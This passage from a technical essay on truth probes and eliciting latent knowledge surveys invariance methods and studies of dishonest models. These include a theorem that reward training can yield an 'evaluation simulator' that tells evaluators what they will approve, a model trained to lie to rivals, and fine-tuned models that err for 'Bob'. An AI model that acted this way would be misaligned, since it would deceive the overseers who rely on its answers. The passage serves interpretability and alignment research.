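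In practice, the method did only slightly better than a simple one that used only labels. EleutherAI tested both on models trained to make systematic errors whenever the prompt mentioned "Bob". The method scored 0.648 at its best settings and the simple one scored 0.63, where 0.5 means guessing. EleutherAI judged that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful".

Consistency across prompts is better evidence of a coherent belief than of a true one. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of several hundred cases, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They inferred a model's degree of belief, a single number, from its answers to some of the questions and used it to predict its answers to the others. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about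 80 to 95% of the time. The calculation does not require the belief to be correct. The belief also depended partly on context. When two models reasoned about the same case several times, the line of reasoning they followed accounted for about half of the variation in their stated probabilities.

Changing the prompt template is mostly another form of paraphrasing. If the template suggests a speaker, as the Professor Smith prompt does, it also changes whose beliefs the model draws on. This can separate truth from a character's belief, although Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting a model to play a historical figure changed its answers far more than its truth-probe scores. Changing the template does not change what the public or experts believe. A template can also change the question by accident. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) found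 that models asked to confirm what a user believes sometimes check whether the belief is true instead, and that how often they do so depends on the verb.

Using topics as environments is more promising, because people are right more often about some subjects than others. But researchers tend to keep only the statements they can label with confidence, and on those, what people believe matches the truth in every topic. A dataset with sections on animals, cities and chemistry may therefore provide three environments without including any statement on which belief and truth differ.

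Translating a statement doesn't change whether it is true, but popular beliefs can differ between communities. In South Korea, for example, many people have believed that sleeping in a closed room with an electric fan running can be fatal. Translating that claim into Korean might help separate truth from local belief, although translating "cats are mammals" would not. This would work only if the model represented Korean speakers' beliefs separately from everyone else's. Andreas surveys evidence only from English and expects models to be worse at inferring an author's state of mind in languages with less training text.

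### From truth to label

When people supply the labels, a variation that does change belief relative to truth can still lead a test of invariance to keep belief, as with the labellers above whose error rate varied. This is because their labels come at the end of a chain of causes:

$$\text{truth}\;\to\;\text{evidence}\;\to\;\text{human belief}\;\to\;\text{label}$$

In the diamond example, the state of the vault affects the footage, the footage affects what the viewer believes, and the viewer writes that belief down as the label. The truth therefore affects the label only through the viewer's belief.

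Suppose that in one environment the evidence points to the truth 99% of the time, people draw the right conclusion from it 95% of the time, and they record their conclusion correctly 98% of the time. In a second environment, tampering means the evidence points to the truth only 80% of the time. In a third, there is no tampering, but tired labellers draw the right conclusion only 80% of the time. If all these errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, each feature matches the label at the following rates.

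| Feature | Ordinary conditions | Tampered evidence | Tired labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | 76% | 78% |
| What the evidence suggests | 93% | 93% | 79% |
| What the labeller believes | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Comparing the first two environments rules out truth and keeps both evidence and belief. Adding the third leaves only belief. Invariant causal prediction would correctly return belief, because belief directly causes the recorded label, even though the researcher was looking for truth.

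One way round this is to use labels that don't depend on anyone's judgement, such as the result of running a program. But a program can pass every test and still be wrong, so "passes the tests" becomes another feature that can be confused with truth.

### What correct feedback cannot guarantee

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved what can go wrong when an AI system learns from an evaluator's feedback how to answer questions. They represent the situation as a causal diagram containing the facts, the system's answer, the evaluator's verdict and the reward. Changes in how the facts behave produce different distributions, which serve as the environments. A system is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions if it earns the highest possible expected reward in each.

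An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives whatever the system considers most likely. A football referee who trusts a usually reliable linesman and repeats the linesman's mistake is honest but not truthful. The two coincide for a sufficiently capable system with enough information, so rewarding correct answers looks like a reasonable way to train for honesty.

The difficulty is what Friedl and colleagues call *goal-environment ambiguity*. Let $U$ be the intended reward, $\tilde U$ another possible goal and $S$ the set of training distributions. Training is ambiguous between the two if, for every distribution $\sigma$ in $S$,

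$$\arg\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U]=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U],$$

where $\pi$ is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing answers. In other words, the same policies are best for both goals throughout training.

One example is a system that learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels, all of which are right in training. The system could learn to predict whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say about it. The two predictions are the same on the training code, but they differ on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

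Suppose a training method might produce any system that is robustly capable in training, and training is ambiguous between the intended goal $U$ and another goal $\tilde U$ that leads to much worse results in some other distribution. Lemma 1 states that the method might then produce a system that pursues the wrong goal in that distribution. The proof uses a system that pursues $\tilde U$ perfectly everywhere. Because training is ambiguous, this system also does perfectly on $U$ in training, so the method might produce it, but it does badly on $U$ in the other distribution.

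Theorem 5.1 states that if an evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* in training, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator. Learnable mistakes are cases where, given what the system can observe, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose the engineer approves 90% of programs with a certain flaw that the system can recognise. Calling such a program correct earns the reward 90% of the time, and calling it incorrect only 10%, so the best policy is to give the false answer. Random mistakes need not have this effect. If the engineer misjudged a random 10% of all programs, the honest answer would still earn the reward 90% of the time.

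This theorem is about systems that have fully optimised their reward, and its proof assumes that an answer affects only the reward. A less capable system might not learn the engineer's weaknesses and could stay honest. More training on the same feedback would then make it less honest.

Theorem 5.2 assumes an evaluator who is always right in training but makes mistakes in some other distribution. If the training method is *indifferent* between robustly capable systems, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system, even with perfect labels on every training question. The proof applies Lemma 1 to the two goals of saying what is true and saying what the evaluator will conclude.

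Theorem 5.2 shows only that honesty is not certain, which is weaker than the impossibility claimed in the paper's title. It doesn't estimate how likely a simulator is. The result depends mainly on indifference, which Friedl and colleagues define to mean that, as far as the developers know, training could produce either an honest reporter or a simulator. Real training methods do have biases, and the theorem would not apply to developers who knew that theirs favoured honest reporters. An unknown bias doesn't help, since it might just as well favour the simulator. Burns and colleagues' expectation that few features behave like truth would help if it were correct.

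The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine a system's internals as well as its answers, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback. But internal representations aren't marked as beliefs or non-beliefs, a difficulty that *Two challenges for ELK* raises. A probe trained on labels can also face the same ambiguity as the system it examines.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the prescribed answer always matches the true bit, so a probe trained only on ally conversations could be learning either. Jayabahu tested such probes on a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to lie to rivals every time. In conversations with rivals, the probes ranked a case with bit 1 above a case with bit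 0 only 0.6% of the time. They were tracking the prescribed answer almost perfectly, but someone who took them for truth probes might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth.

Checking the probes on more ally conversations would not have revealed the problem. In a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both perfectly accurate on new ally conversations. On rival conversations, one ranked the true bit correctly 8% of the time and the other 98.6%. For the Gemma model, adding rival conversations labelled with the true bit to the training data raised the score from 0.6% to 100%. Those probes also had about twice as many training examples, and they may have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. Still, the result shows that the information was there.

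## Checking whether a set of environments can separate two features

Adding conversations with rivals fixed Jayabahu's probes because it changed the relation between the true bit and the answer the model was supposed to give. Research on invariance often addresses the need for such changes by assuming that the environments are "sufficiently diverse", which doesn't specify what a researcher should check. Patel replaces the phrase with two conditions, one about the target's effects and one about its causes.

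### Disturbing the effects and shifting the causes

In the earlier diamond example, the target is whether the diamond is still in the vault, which someone checks by opening it. This depends on whether a thief gets in and whether a clamp on the pedestal holds. We assume that after a break-in, the diamond remains 90% of the time if the clamp holds and 20% of the time if it fails. The camera footage is an effect of the target, and the weather outside is neither a cause nor an effect of it.

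Patel calls the condition on effects *descendant activation*. If a set of features includes any direct or indirect effect of the target, the distribution of the target given that set must differ between at least two environments. In practice, some environment has to disturb the process that leads from the target to the effect. Suppose the footage is 95% accurate in every environment, and that when a thief has got in, the clamp has failed, and the footage shows a diamond, the diamond is really there 83% of the time. This percentage is the same in every environment, so the set of thief, clamp and footage passes a test of invariance. Now add an environment where thieves tamper with the camera, so that it shows a diamond in half of the cases where there is none. In that environment, the percentage falls to 32%, so the set fails the test.

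*Parent activation* is the matching condition for causes. If a set leaves out any cause of the target, the distribution of the target given that set must again differ between two environments. Suppose the clamp holds 80% of the time in every environment. The diamond then survives 76% of break-ins in each one, so the thief looks like the only cause and nothing in the data shows that the clamp matters. Adding an environment where the clamp holds only half the time reveals its effect, because the survival rate there drops to 55%. Changing a cause does not always reveal its effect, because another cause can mask it. For example, if no thief ever gets in, the diamond stays in place however bad the clamp is.

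Given both conditions, and the usual assumption that no environment alters the target's own mechanism, Patel proves that the sets that pass are exactly

$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{inv}}=\{S:\ \mathrm{PA}(Y)\subseteq S,\ \ S\cap \mathrm{DE}(Y)=\emptyset\},$$

where $\mathrm{PA}(Y)$ is the set of direct causes of the target and $\mathrm{DE}(Y)$ is the set of its effects. In the vault, "thief and clamp" passes, and so does "thief, clamp and weather", because the weather, like the background beside a cow's shape, adds nothing once the causes are known. The causes form the smallest set that passes, but not the only one. Membership of a passing set is therefore no evidence that a feature is a cause.

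The theorem nearly assumes its conclusion, since its two conditions together say that every other set fails. Researchers can still use it to diagnose whether they lack an environment that disturbs an effect or one that shifts a cause. It also assumes that no unmeasured factor influences both the target and the features. The researcher has to decide what the target is before applying the theorem, because if the target is human labels, the result will still reflect what the labelers believe rather than what is true.

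*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) gives computable versions of these conditions for linear models with normally distributed noise. Suppose a candidate set omits some causes, and each omitted cause $j$ has coefficient $\beta_j$, and mean $\mu_j^e$ and variance $(\sigma_j^e)^2$ in environment $e$. The omission is detectable if either $\sum_j \beta_j\mu_j^e$ or $\sum_j \beta_j^2(\sigma_j^e)^2$ differs between two environments. Now suppose the set contains all the causes but also some effects, and each included effect $j$ responds to the target with strength $\alpha_j^e$ and has noise variance $(\sigma_j^e)^2$. The addition is detectable if $\sum_j (\alpha_j^e)^2/(\sigma_j^e)^2$ differs between two environments. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and a third condition covers sets that both omit causes and add effects.

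All of these expressions are sums, so it isn't enough for each feature to vary, because the changes can cancel. For example, two omitted causes can shift in opposite directions, or one effect can become more informative as another becomes less informative.

### What the tests miss

Patel checked the theorem on eight simulated systems, each with eight candidate features, three causes and five environments. With a sample size of 1,000, the true set of causes passed every time, and every set with only some of the causes failed, as did every effect tested alone. Sets of the causes plus one harmless variable passed 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the sample size. But the procedure has to get many such decisions right at once, and the true causes passed and every smaller set failed in only 38% of the systems with a sample size of 500, 75% with 1,000 and 88% with 2,000.

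In another experiment, Patel removed parent activation. When the procedure reported the intersection of the passing sets, it mostly returned nothing, and the overlap between the reported and true causes fell from 0.41 to 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match.

The tests themselves were a bigger problem. A test of invariance has to compare environments at the same feature values, and environments that differ enough to be informative may share few of them. This caused the two false-rejection rates already mentioned, 0.493 and 1.000 against an intended 0.05. The design with the 0.493 rate groups examples by a model's prediction of the target and compares environments within each group, but examples with the same prediction can have quite different features. The design with the 1.000 rate has to estimate an example's environment from its features, and it fails when the features identify the environment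 almost perfectly, as they did here.

The design that Patel adopted groups examples by the features themselves. It had error rates between 0.060 and 0.087, but it detected an added effect of the target only 28% of the time. In the vault example, the footage would usually pass such a test. A version without the grouping detected the added effect 86% of the time, but its rate of false rejections reached 0.160 in one type of system. A report that a feature "passed an invariance test" therefore means little unless it also states how often the test rejects a set known to be invariant and how often it detects an effect that the researcher has planted.

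### How many environments are enough

Arjovsky and colleagues gave a count for linear models in their original paper on invariant risk minimisation. According to Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, the theorem says roughly that if the data have $d$ dimensions and the learned representation has $r$, then

$$d-r+\frac{d}{r}$$

environments are enough for a classifier that is optimal in all of them to be optimal in every other environment too, barring unlucky coincidences. For a probe that reads a single direction from 3,584 activations, this gives 3,583 + 3,584 = 7,167 environments. That number is sufficient, but the theorem doesn't show that it is necessary.

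Rosenfeld and colleagues found a sharper bound on the number of environments needed, which depends on the number of spurious features rather than the dimension of the data. In their model, the label is positive or negative with fixed probabilities. Some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, and $d_e$ spurious features have a relation that varies. All the features are normally distributed around means that depend on the label, and the observed data are a linear mixture of them. The researcher has unlimited examples from $E$ environments. If $E>d_e$, every linear representation that satisfies the invariance constraint and has a non-trivial classifier uses only the invariant features, again barring coincidences. If $E\le d_e$ and the means of the spurious features are linearly independent across environments, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses spurious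 features and has a lower error than the correct one, so the method selects the wrong representation even with perfect optimisation.

For example, suppose two spurious features each have a variance of 1. For positive labels, their means are 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second, and for negative labels the signs are reversed. Each feature predicts the label better in one environment than in the other, so neither passes the invariance check alone. But their sum passes, because it has a mean of 3 for positive labels and an equally strong relation to the label in both environments. Adding a third environment with means of 3 and 3 raises the sum's mean to 6 there, and no combination of the two features then passes. If the third environment instead had means of 0 and 3, the sum's mean would stay at 3 and the sum would still pass, as it would after adding a hundred more environments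 whose means add up to 3.

In this model, a good design has one baseline environment plus one environment for each spurious feature, in which only that feature's relation to the label changes. This uses $d_e+1$ environments, the smallest number that can work. Collecting environments without a plan may require far more of them, and even then they may never suffice. The same applies to features that compete with truth, such as expert and public opinion. If experts become less reliable in the same environment where the public becomes more reliable, a blend of the two opinions can look perfectly stable.

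No such count carries over to non-linear representations. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a non-linear predictor that uses only the invariant features near the data from the training environments and all the features everywhere else. It matches the correct predictor on all but a tiny fraction of the training data, and its penalty in the practical algorithm is almost zero. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like a predictor from ordinary training, and if the spurious correlations reverse there, it is wrong almost every time. The construction proves that such a predictor exists but doesn't show that training would find it. Even so, a low penalty and good accuracy in the available environments cannot rule it out unless those environments cover the situations where the researcher plans to use the predictor.

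The algorithm matters as well. Kamath and colleagues studied a stripped-down version of the coloured digits in which shape matches the label 90% of the time, and colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The full constraint in invariant risk minimisation leads to a predictor that uses only shape, and any two environments with different match rates for colour are enough to find it. The practical algorithm imposes a weaker constraint. Write $\varphi(X)$ for the prediction and $Y$ for the label. With squared error, the practical version requires only that

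$$\mathbb{E}^e\big[(\varphi(X)-Y)\,\varphi(X)\big]=0$$

in every environment, which means that multiplying all the predictions by a constant would not reduce the error. Certain mixtures of shape and colour satisfy this equation in every environment of this kind, and one of them has a lower training error than shape alone.

When colour matched the label only 10% of the time, this mixture had an error of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for shape alone. The method designed to ignore colour relied on it more than ordinary training did. A set of environments in which colour's average match rate lies between 29% and 71% would help, but adding even infinitely many environments would not if colour matched the label more than 72% of the time in all of them.

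Kamath and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, that under the full constraint almost any two environments are enough to identify all the invariances. This requires that there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, and that their probabilities are analytic functions (a strong form of smoothness) of some underlying settings. Colour's match rate is such a setting, but a change of data source or character may not be a change in one.

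### Two environments, then a third

*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that assigns a probability to each candidate set instead of accepting or rejecting it. In one of its simulated examples, a single environment breaks a tie.

There are two features, a cause $x_1$ and an effect $x_2$. The cause has a mean of 0, 2 and 5 in the three environments. In all of them,

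$$y=x_1+0.5+\text{noise}.$$

In the first two environments the effect follows the target alone, and in the third it also depends directly on the cause:

$$x_2=y+0.1+\text{noise}\quad\text{(environments 1 and 2)},\qquad x_2=x_1+y+0.1+\text{noise}\quad\text{(environment 3)}.$$

Every noise term has a standard deviation of 0.1, as does $x_1$ around its mean.

With only the first two environments, the empty set fails because the average of $y$ rises from 0.5 to 2.5. The effect alone fails too, because the same value of $x_2$ points to a higher $y$ in the environment where $y$ is usually higher. The cause alone passes. So do the cause and the effect together, since the best prediction from both is

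$$\hat y=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+0.2$$

in each environment, with the same spread of errors. In the third environment the best prediction becomes $\hat y=\tfrac12x_2+0.2$. A typical example there has $x_1=5$, $y=5.5$ and $x_2=10.6$, for which the old formula predicts 8.0. The pair now fails, and only the cause is left.

| Candidate set | Environments 1 and 2 | All three environments |
|---|---|---|
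| Neither feature | fails | fails |
| Cause | passes | passes |
| Effect | fails | fails |
| Cause and effect | passes | fails |

With 200 examples per environment, the method split its probability between the two passing sets after two environments and concentrated it on the cause after three.

How much the third environment matters depends on what the researcher does with the passing sets. Invariant causal prediction takes their intersection, which is the cause even with only two environments. With those two environments, invariant risk minimisation would choose the predictor that uses both features, because its errors have half the variance, and this predictor would fail badly in the third. Wu and colleagues give a second example, where taking the intersection is the weaker approach. Both features are causes, but the second has the same distribution in the first two environments, so the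 first passes without it. The intersection then misses the second cause until a third environment shifts its distribution.

In the first example, the third environment separates the two sets by changing how the effect arises, as descendant activation requires. If it had only moved the mean of $x_1$ to 5, both sets would still have passed. The example also depends on the assumption that all relations are linear, because the environments share almost no values of $x_1$ at which a test could compare them directly. The values cluster tightly around 0, 2 and 5.

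### Near-ties

A researcher is more likely to face two features that differ slightly than an exact tie. Samples vary randomly, so no feature has exactly the same measured relation to the target in every environment. Kamath and colleagues imitated this variation by changing the match rates in three environments by up to half a percentage point. When they applied the practical constraint exactly, the only predictor they obtained ignored its input. An algorithm therefore has to allow small differences, which means it will also accept a spurious feature whose relation to the target changes only a little.

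In the coloured-digits example, the evidence against colour weakens quickly as the environments become more alike. If colour matches the label in a fraction $p_e$ of the images, the correlation between them is $\rho_e=2p_e-1$. Under squared error, a predictor that uses only colour, outputting $a$ for one colour and $-a$ for the other, incurs a penalty of $a^2(a-\rho_e)^2$ in that environment. With match rates of 80% and 90%, the correlations are 0.6 and 0.8, the best compromise is $a=0.7$, and the penalty is 0.0049 in each environment. With match rates of 84.5% and 85.5%, the gap is ten times smaller and the penalty is 0.000049, which is a hundred times smaller.

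The researcher can give the penalty a hundred times more weight, but this also magnifies random variation. Detecting a gap of $\delta$ between two match rates near 85%, with the usual 5% false positive rate and an 80% chance of success, requires about $2/\delta^2$ examples in each environment. A gap of 10 percentage points requires 200 examples, a gap of 5 requires 800, and a gap of 1 requires 20,000.

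Wu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for their method. The probability it gives to wrong sets shrinks in proportion to

$$e^{-\kappa\, n\, E\, \mu_{\min}},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples per environment, $E$ is the number of environments and $\kappa$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The quantity $\mu_{\min}$ describes the wrong set that comes closest to passing, and measures how far the target's distribution given that set departs, on average, from the distribution in the pooled data. If $\mu_{\min}$ is halved, the researcher needs twice as much data for the same confidence. If it is zero, no amount of data is enough.

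An invariance penalty can also miss a spurious feature because the feature is very accurate. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that if a predictor's total training error is at most $\delta$, its penalty in each environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ limits how fast the slope of the error can change. When the training environments are alike, a spurious feature can give a low error, and therefore a low penalty, in all of them. The risk is greater with large networks, which can fit the training data almost perfectly using many different features. Yoshida and Slavakis propose exaggerating the differences between environments during training, and report better results than earlier variants on simulated data and images. This can strengthen a faint signal, but it can't help if a feature behaves identically in every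 environment, because there is no difference to exaggerate.

Invariant risk minimisation can work well, even on text, when a cue's reliability differs clearly between training environments. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on book reviews, news articles and film plots, after adding three kinds of misleading cue. In one version, they inserted a word that matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In another, a hidden factor influenced both the label and the cue, and the cue failed to match that factor 1% or 10% of the time. In the third, they selected examples so that the cue agreed with the label in 70% or 90% of them. They reversed the cue in all the test data. Invariant risk minimisation beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of cue and dataset, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage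 points. On data like the training data, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ordinary training, because it discards a cue that is useful there.

Grunenwald and colleagues then varied how much the cue's strength differed between the two environments, and report that the method still rejected the cues when the difference was small. It may have helped that they kept a pretrained language model fixed and trained only one linear layer on top of it, which left the classifier little room to memorise the training environments. Linear probes on a language model's activations share this advantage. With more natural cues, such as the names of actors, the method needed careful tuning of the penalty's weight, because these cues also carry legitimate meaning.

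Earlier work that Grunenwald and colleagues review supports constructing environments deliberately. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, researchers gained little by using genres of text as environments. They did better with environments built to differ in how common a known misleading cue was. Genres differ in vocabulary, length and subject, but these differences don't help if the misleading cue works equally well in every genre.

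### Features hidden inside a representation

The vault example comes with a list of features, such as the clamp and the footage. In a language model, a researcher has to find the features among thousands of activations. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (Bing, Wahl and colleagues, 2023) examines whether invariance can recover hidden variables of this sort. It assumes very favorable conditions, including unlimited data and environments that can set all the hidden variables to any values.

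Let $Z$ be the hidden variables, $X=g(Z)$ what the researcher observes, and $Y=f(Z)+\text{noise}$ the target. Bing and colleagues prove that the predictor with the smallest worst-case error is unique on the data that can occur. It is $f\circ g^{-1}$, which first recovers the hidden variables and then applies the true mechanism. Prediction is therefore robust. But for any invertible transformation $\Psi$,

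$$f\circ g^{-1}=\big(f\circ\Psi^{-1}\big)\circ\big(\Psi\circ g^{-1}\big).$$

The right-hand side gives the same predictions using a different set of internal variables, so we cannot tell from the predictions which set is real.

Suppose a rater's score for an answer is its correctness plus its clarity. One representation stores correctness and clarity separately, and its classifier adds them. Another stores their sum and their difference, and its classifier uses only the sum. Both predict the score equally well in every environment, including those that change correctness and clarity arbitrarily, but the second has no single variable for correctness. Either representation works for predicting scores, but a researcher who wants to know which answers are correct has to separate correctness from clarity, which invariance doesn't do.

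Requiring $f$ to be linear does not solve the problem, because Bing and colleagues show that it restricts the transformation in only one dimension and leaves the others free. They suggest further assumptions, such as a linear relation between the hidden variables and the data, or sparse connections. They also cite methods that use knowledge of which variable each environment changed. For example, if a researcher rewrote the answers to make them clearer without changing their content, any change in the representation should reflect clarity.

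### An audit

Before relying on a set of environments, a researcher can list every rival to the wanted feature in a table. Each row should give an environment that changes the rival's relation to the wanted feature, the size of that change, and the number of cases of each kind where the two features disagree. Ideally, each environment changes this relation for only one rival, so that no combination of rivals stays stable across the environments.

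Suppose a researcher has 2,000 textbook statements on which truth and the six competing features all agree, and has added three smaller collections. The figures below are invented.

| Rival to truth | Environment that changes its relation to truth | Agreement with truth there | True, but the rival rejects it | False, but the rival accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What most people believe | 500 statements about common misconceptions | 40% | 120 | 180 |
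| What experts believe | | | | |
| What the labeller would mark true | | | | |
| What a character in the prompt thinks | 400 statements put to Aristotle | 70% | 120 | 0 |
| What a typical truthful author would write | | | | |
| What sounds plausible | 200 well-known facts that sound wrong and well-known errors that sound right | 50% | 60 | 40 |

The changes in the completed rows are large, so a few dozen varied cases would be enough to detect them. The row for Aristotle is still incomplete because it has no falsehoods that he believed, so a probe that accepts any statement that is true or that Aristotle would agree with fits all the data. The labeller's row is empty because the researcher took the labeller's verdicts as the truth, which makes any mistakes in them invisible.

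An empty row means that the tie stands. A probe could score 100% on all four collections and still be tracking what experts believe.

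## Adding cases where a character's belief differs from the truth

The Aristotle row is the easiest one in the audit to complete, because a researcher already knows the facts and what Aristotle thought about them, and can use both to label the cases where they disagree. The researcher keeps the truth of the statements fixed and varies who is speaking or what the speaker believes. Each statement is true or false, and the character would accept or reject it, which gives four cells.

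| | Aristotle would accept it | Aristotle would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| True | The Earth is round | The Earth orbits the Sun |
| False | The Sun orbits the Earth | The Earth is flat |

Suppose a model is playing Aristotle, and a probe scores many statements of each kind. Let $m_{11}$ and $m_{10}$ be the average scores of the true statements that he would accept and reject, and $m_{01}$ and $m_{00}$ the averages of the false ones. The researcher can then calculate

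$$\text{truth effect}=\tfrac12\big[(m_{11}-m_{01})+(m_{10}-m_{00})\big],$$

$$\text{belief effect}=\tfrac12\big[(m_{11}-m_{10})+(m_{01}-m_{00})\big],$$

$$\text{interaction}=m_{11}-m_{10}-m_{01}+m_{00}.$$

If the probe outputs 1 for statements that fit its rule and 0 for the rest, each of the four rules from the truth table produces a different pattern of 1s and 0s.

| What the probe reads | Truth effect | Belief effect | Interaction |
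|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The character's belief | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| True and accepted | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| True or accepted | ½ | ½ | −1 |

The design needs all four cells, just as the truth table needed both the goldfish and the Great Wall statements.

The cells must also match in topic, wording and plausibility, or the probe may respond to one of those instead. Poulis and colleagues found this problem with wording. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, their probes were nearly perfect on statements like "The city of Paris is in France." On negated statements, like "The city of Paris is not in Australia," the same probes ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers didn't have this problem.

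*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) controls the wording by changing one clause in a story. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the two versions. Each version is followed by a statement that the pitcher contains either almond milk or oat milk. The almond statement is true in both versions, but Noor believes it only if she saw the swap. A probe that scores it differently in the two versions must therefore be responding to what Noor saw or believes.

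The researchers trained probes on Mistral 7B's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. On most heads, they did no better than chance at predicting whether Noor believed it, but on a group of heads in the middle layers they exceeded 80% accuracy. So the model represented both properties, and some heads contained information about truth but little about Noor's belief. Truth here means only what the story says happened, which in this story always matches the later event.

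A signal that seems to track belief may also respond to other representations that differ from reality. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports mid-layer heads that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, in tests that included false photographs as well as false beliefs. A researcher who wants to isolate belief could therefore add a version of the story in which an old photograph, rather than Noor's belief, misrepresents the current state of the milk.

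### Models that make mistakes for Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) was an early large test of whether truth and a character's answers can be separated in this way. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. For example, on addition problems Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, and when asked about capitals, he picks the most populous city in the region. Eight base models and 12 datasets gave 96 "quirky" models. EleutherAI tested VINC-S on models of this kind.

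The researchers trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. In Alice's contexts the model's output matches the correct answer, so a probe could learn either, but in Bob's contexts the two differ. The researchers scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true example above a random false one. They then placed the result on a scale where 0% is the performance of a probe trained on Bob's answers and 100% is that of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts.

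| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 66% | 54% |
| Principal component of contrast pairs | 66% | 54% |

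The first five use labels and the last two don't. A difference-in-means probe points from the average activation for false examples to the average for true ones. The right-hand column combines the change of character with easy-to-hard generalisation, and performance there was better with more capable base models.

These figures come from early or middle layers. In later layers, some probes followed the model's output, as some of Jayabahu's did. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe's advantage over chance on Alice's questions was at least 95% of its maximum across layers. This rule needs no labels from Bob's contexts, but they adopted it partly because they had seen that middle layers transferred better to Bob. A researcher with an unfamiliar model can't be sure it will work.

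The results are good evidence that the models represented the correct answer in a way that did not depend on the character named in the prompt. The models also represented Bob's answer, since probes trained on his answers in his contexts tended to keep predicting them when the prompt named Alice. Both features were stable across characters, so stability alone could not have identified the one for the correct answer, and the labels determined which one the probe found.

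Adding Bob's questions without labels made contrast-consistent search perform worse. It recovered 54% on Bob's hard questions when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions. Varying the prompt template also hurt performance. On Mistral 7B, the method recovered 67% with a single template and nothing with a mixture of ten or more, though adding a standard closing question raised this to 52%. New environments of this kind can change which feature a method without labels finds, and the new feature need not be truth.

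### Darwin and the aether

Bob's errors come from fine-tuning, but a model learns about Darwin's errors from the text he and others wrote. Sturgeon and colleagues used 15 historical personas to test whether role-play changes what a model represents as true. Ten are real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five are types, such as a 1930s radio engineer. For each persona, they generated 120 statements in each category. They mainly compare two categories of false statements on matched topics: *era-believed* statements, which the persona would have accepted, and *era-false* statements, which the persona would have rejected. For Darwin, "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" is era-believed.

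They tried four ways of producing a persona in Llama 3.3 70B:

- a system prompt that describes the character;
- up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the context, which never name the person;
- fine-tuning on 300 answers in character;
- Open Character Training, a longer procedure that trains the model to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's worldview, and then on self-descriptions in character.

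For comparison, a fifth intervention used training examples of bad medical advice and involved no historical character. It produced *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples leads to harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

The role-play was convincing under the system prompt and after persona fine-tuning, where a judge model found the character's identity in 100% and 98.4% of answers, respectively. With 32 biographical facts, it found the identity in only 50.4%.

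To measure truth, the researchers trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements and read its score at the end of each test statement. They also tested behaviour by having the model assert a false claim, then either challenging it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or asking a question whose answer depends on the claim.

| Intervention | Protection gap | Lift | Defends the false claim | Reasons from it |
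|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical facts | +0.46 | | | |
| System prompt | +0.86 | | | |
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.93 | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.56 | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The *lift* is how far the false statements moved towards the true ones. The *protection gap* compares how the scores of era-believed and era-false statements changed. Persona fine-tuning had almost no effect on the lift but the largest effect of any method on the protection gap.

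### How a small lift and a large gap can both hold

The lift uses a scale on which the model's average false statement scores 0 and its average true statement scores 1. If $s$ is a statement's raw probe score, its place on this scale is

$$z=\frac{s-\bar s_{\text{false}}}{\bar s_{\text{true}}-\bar s_{\text{false}}},$$

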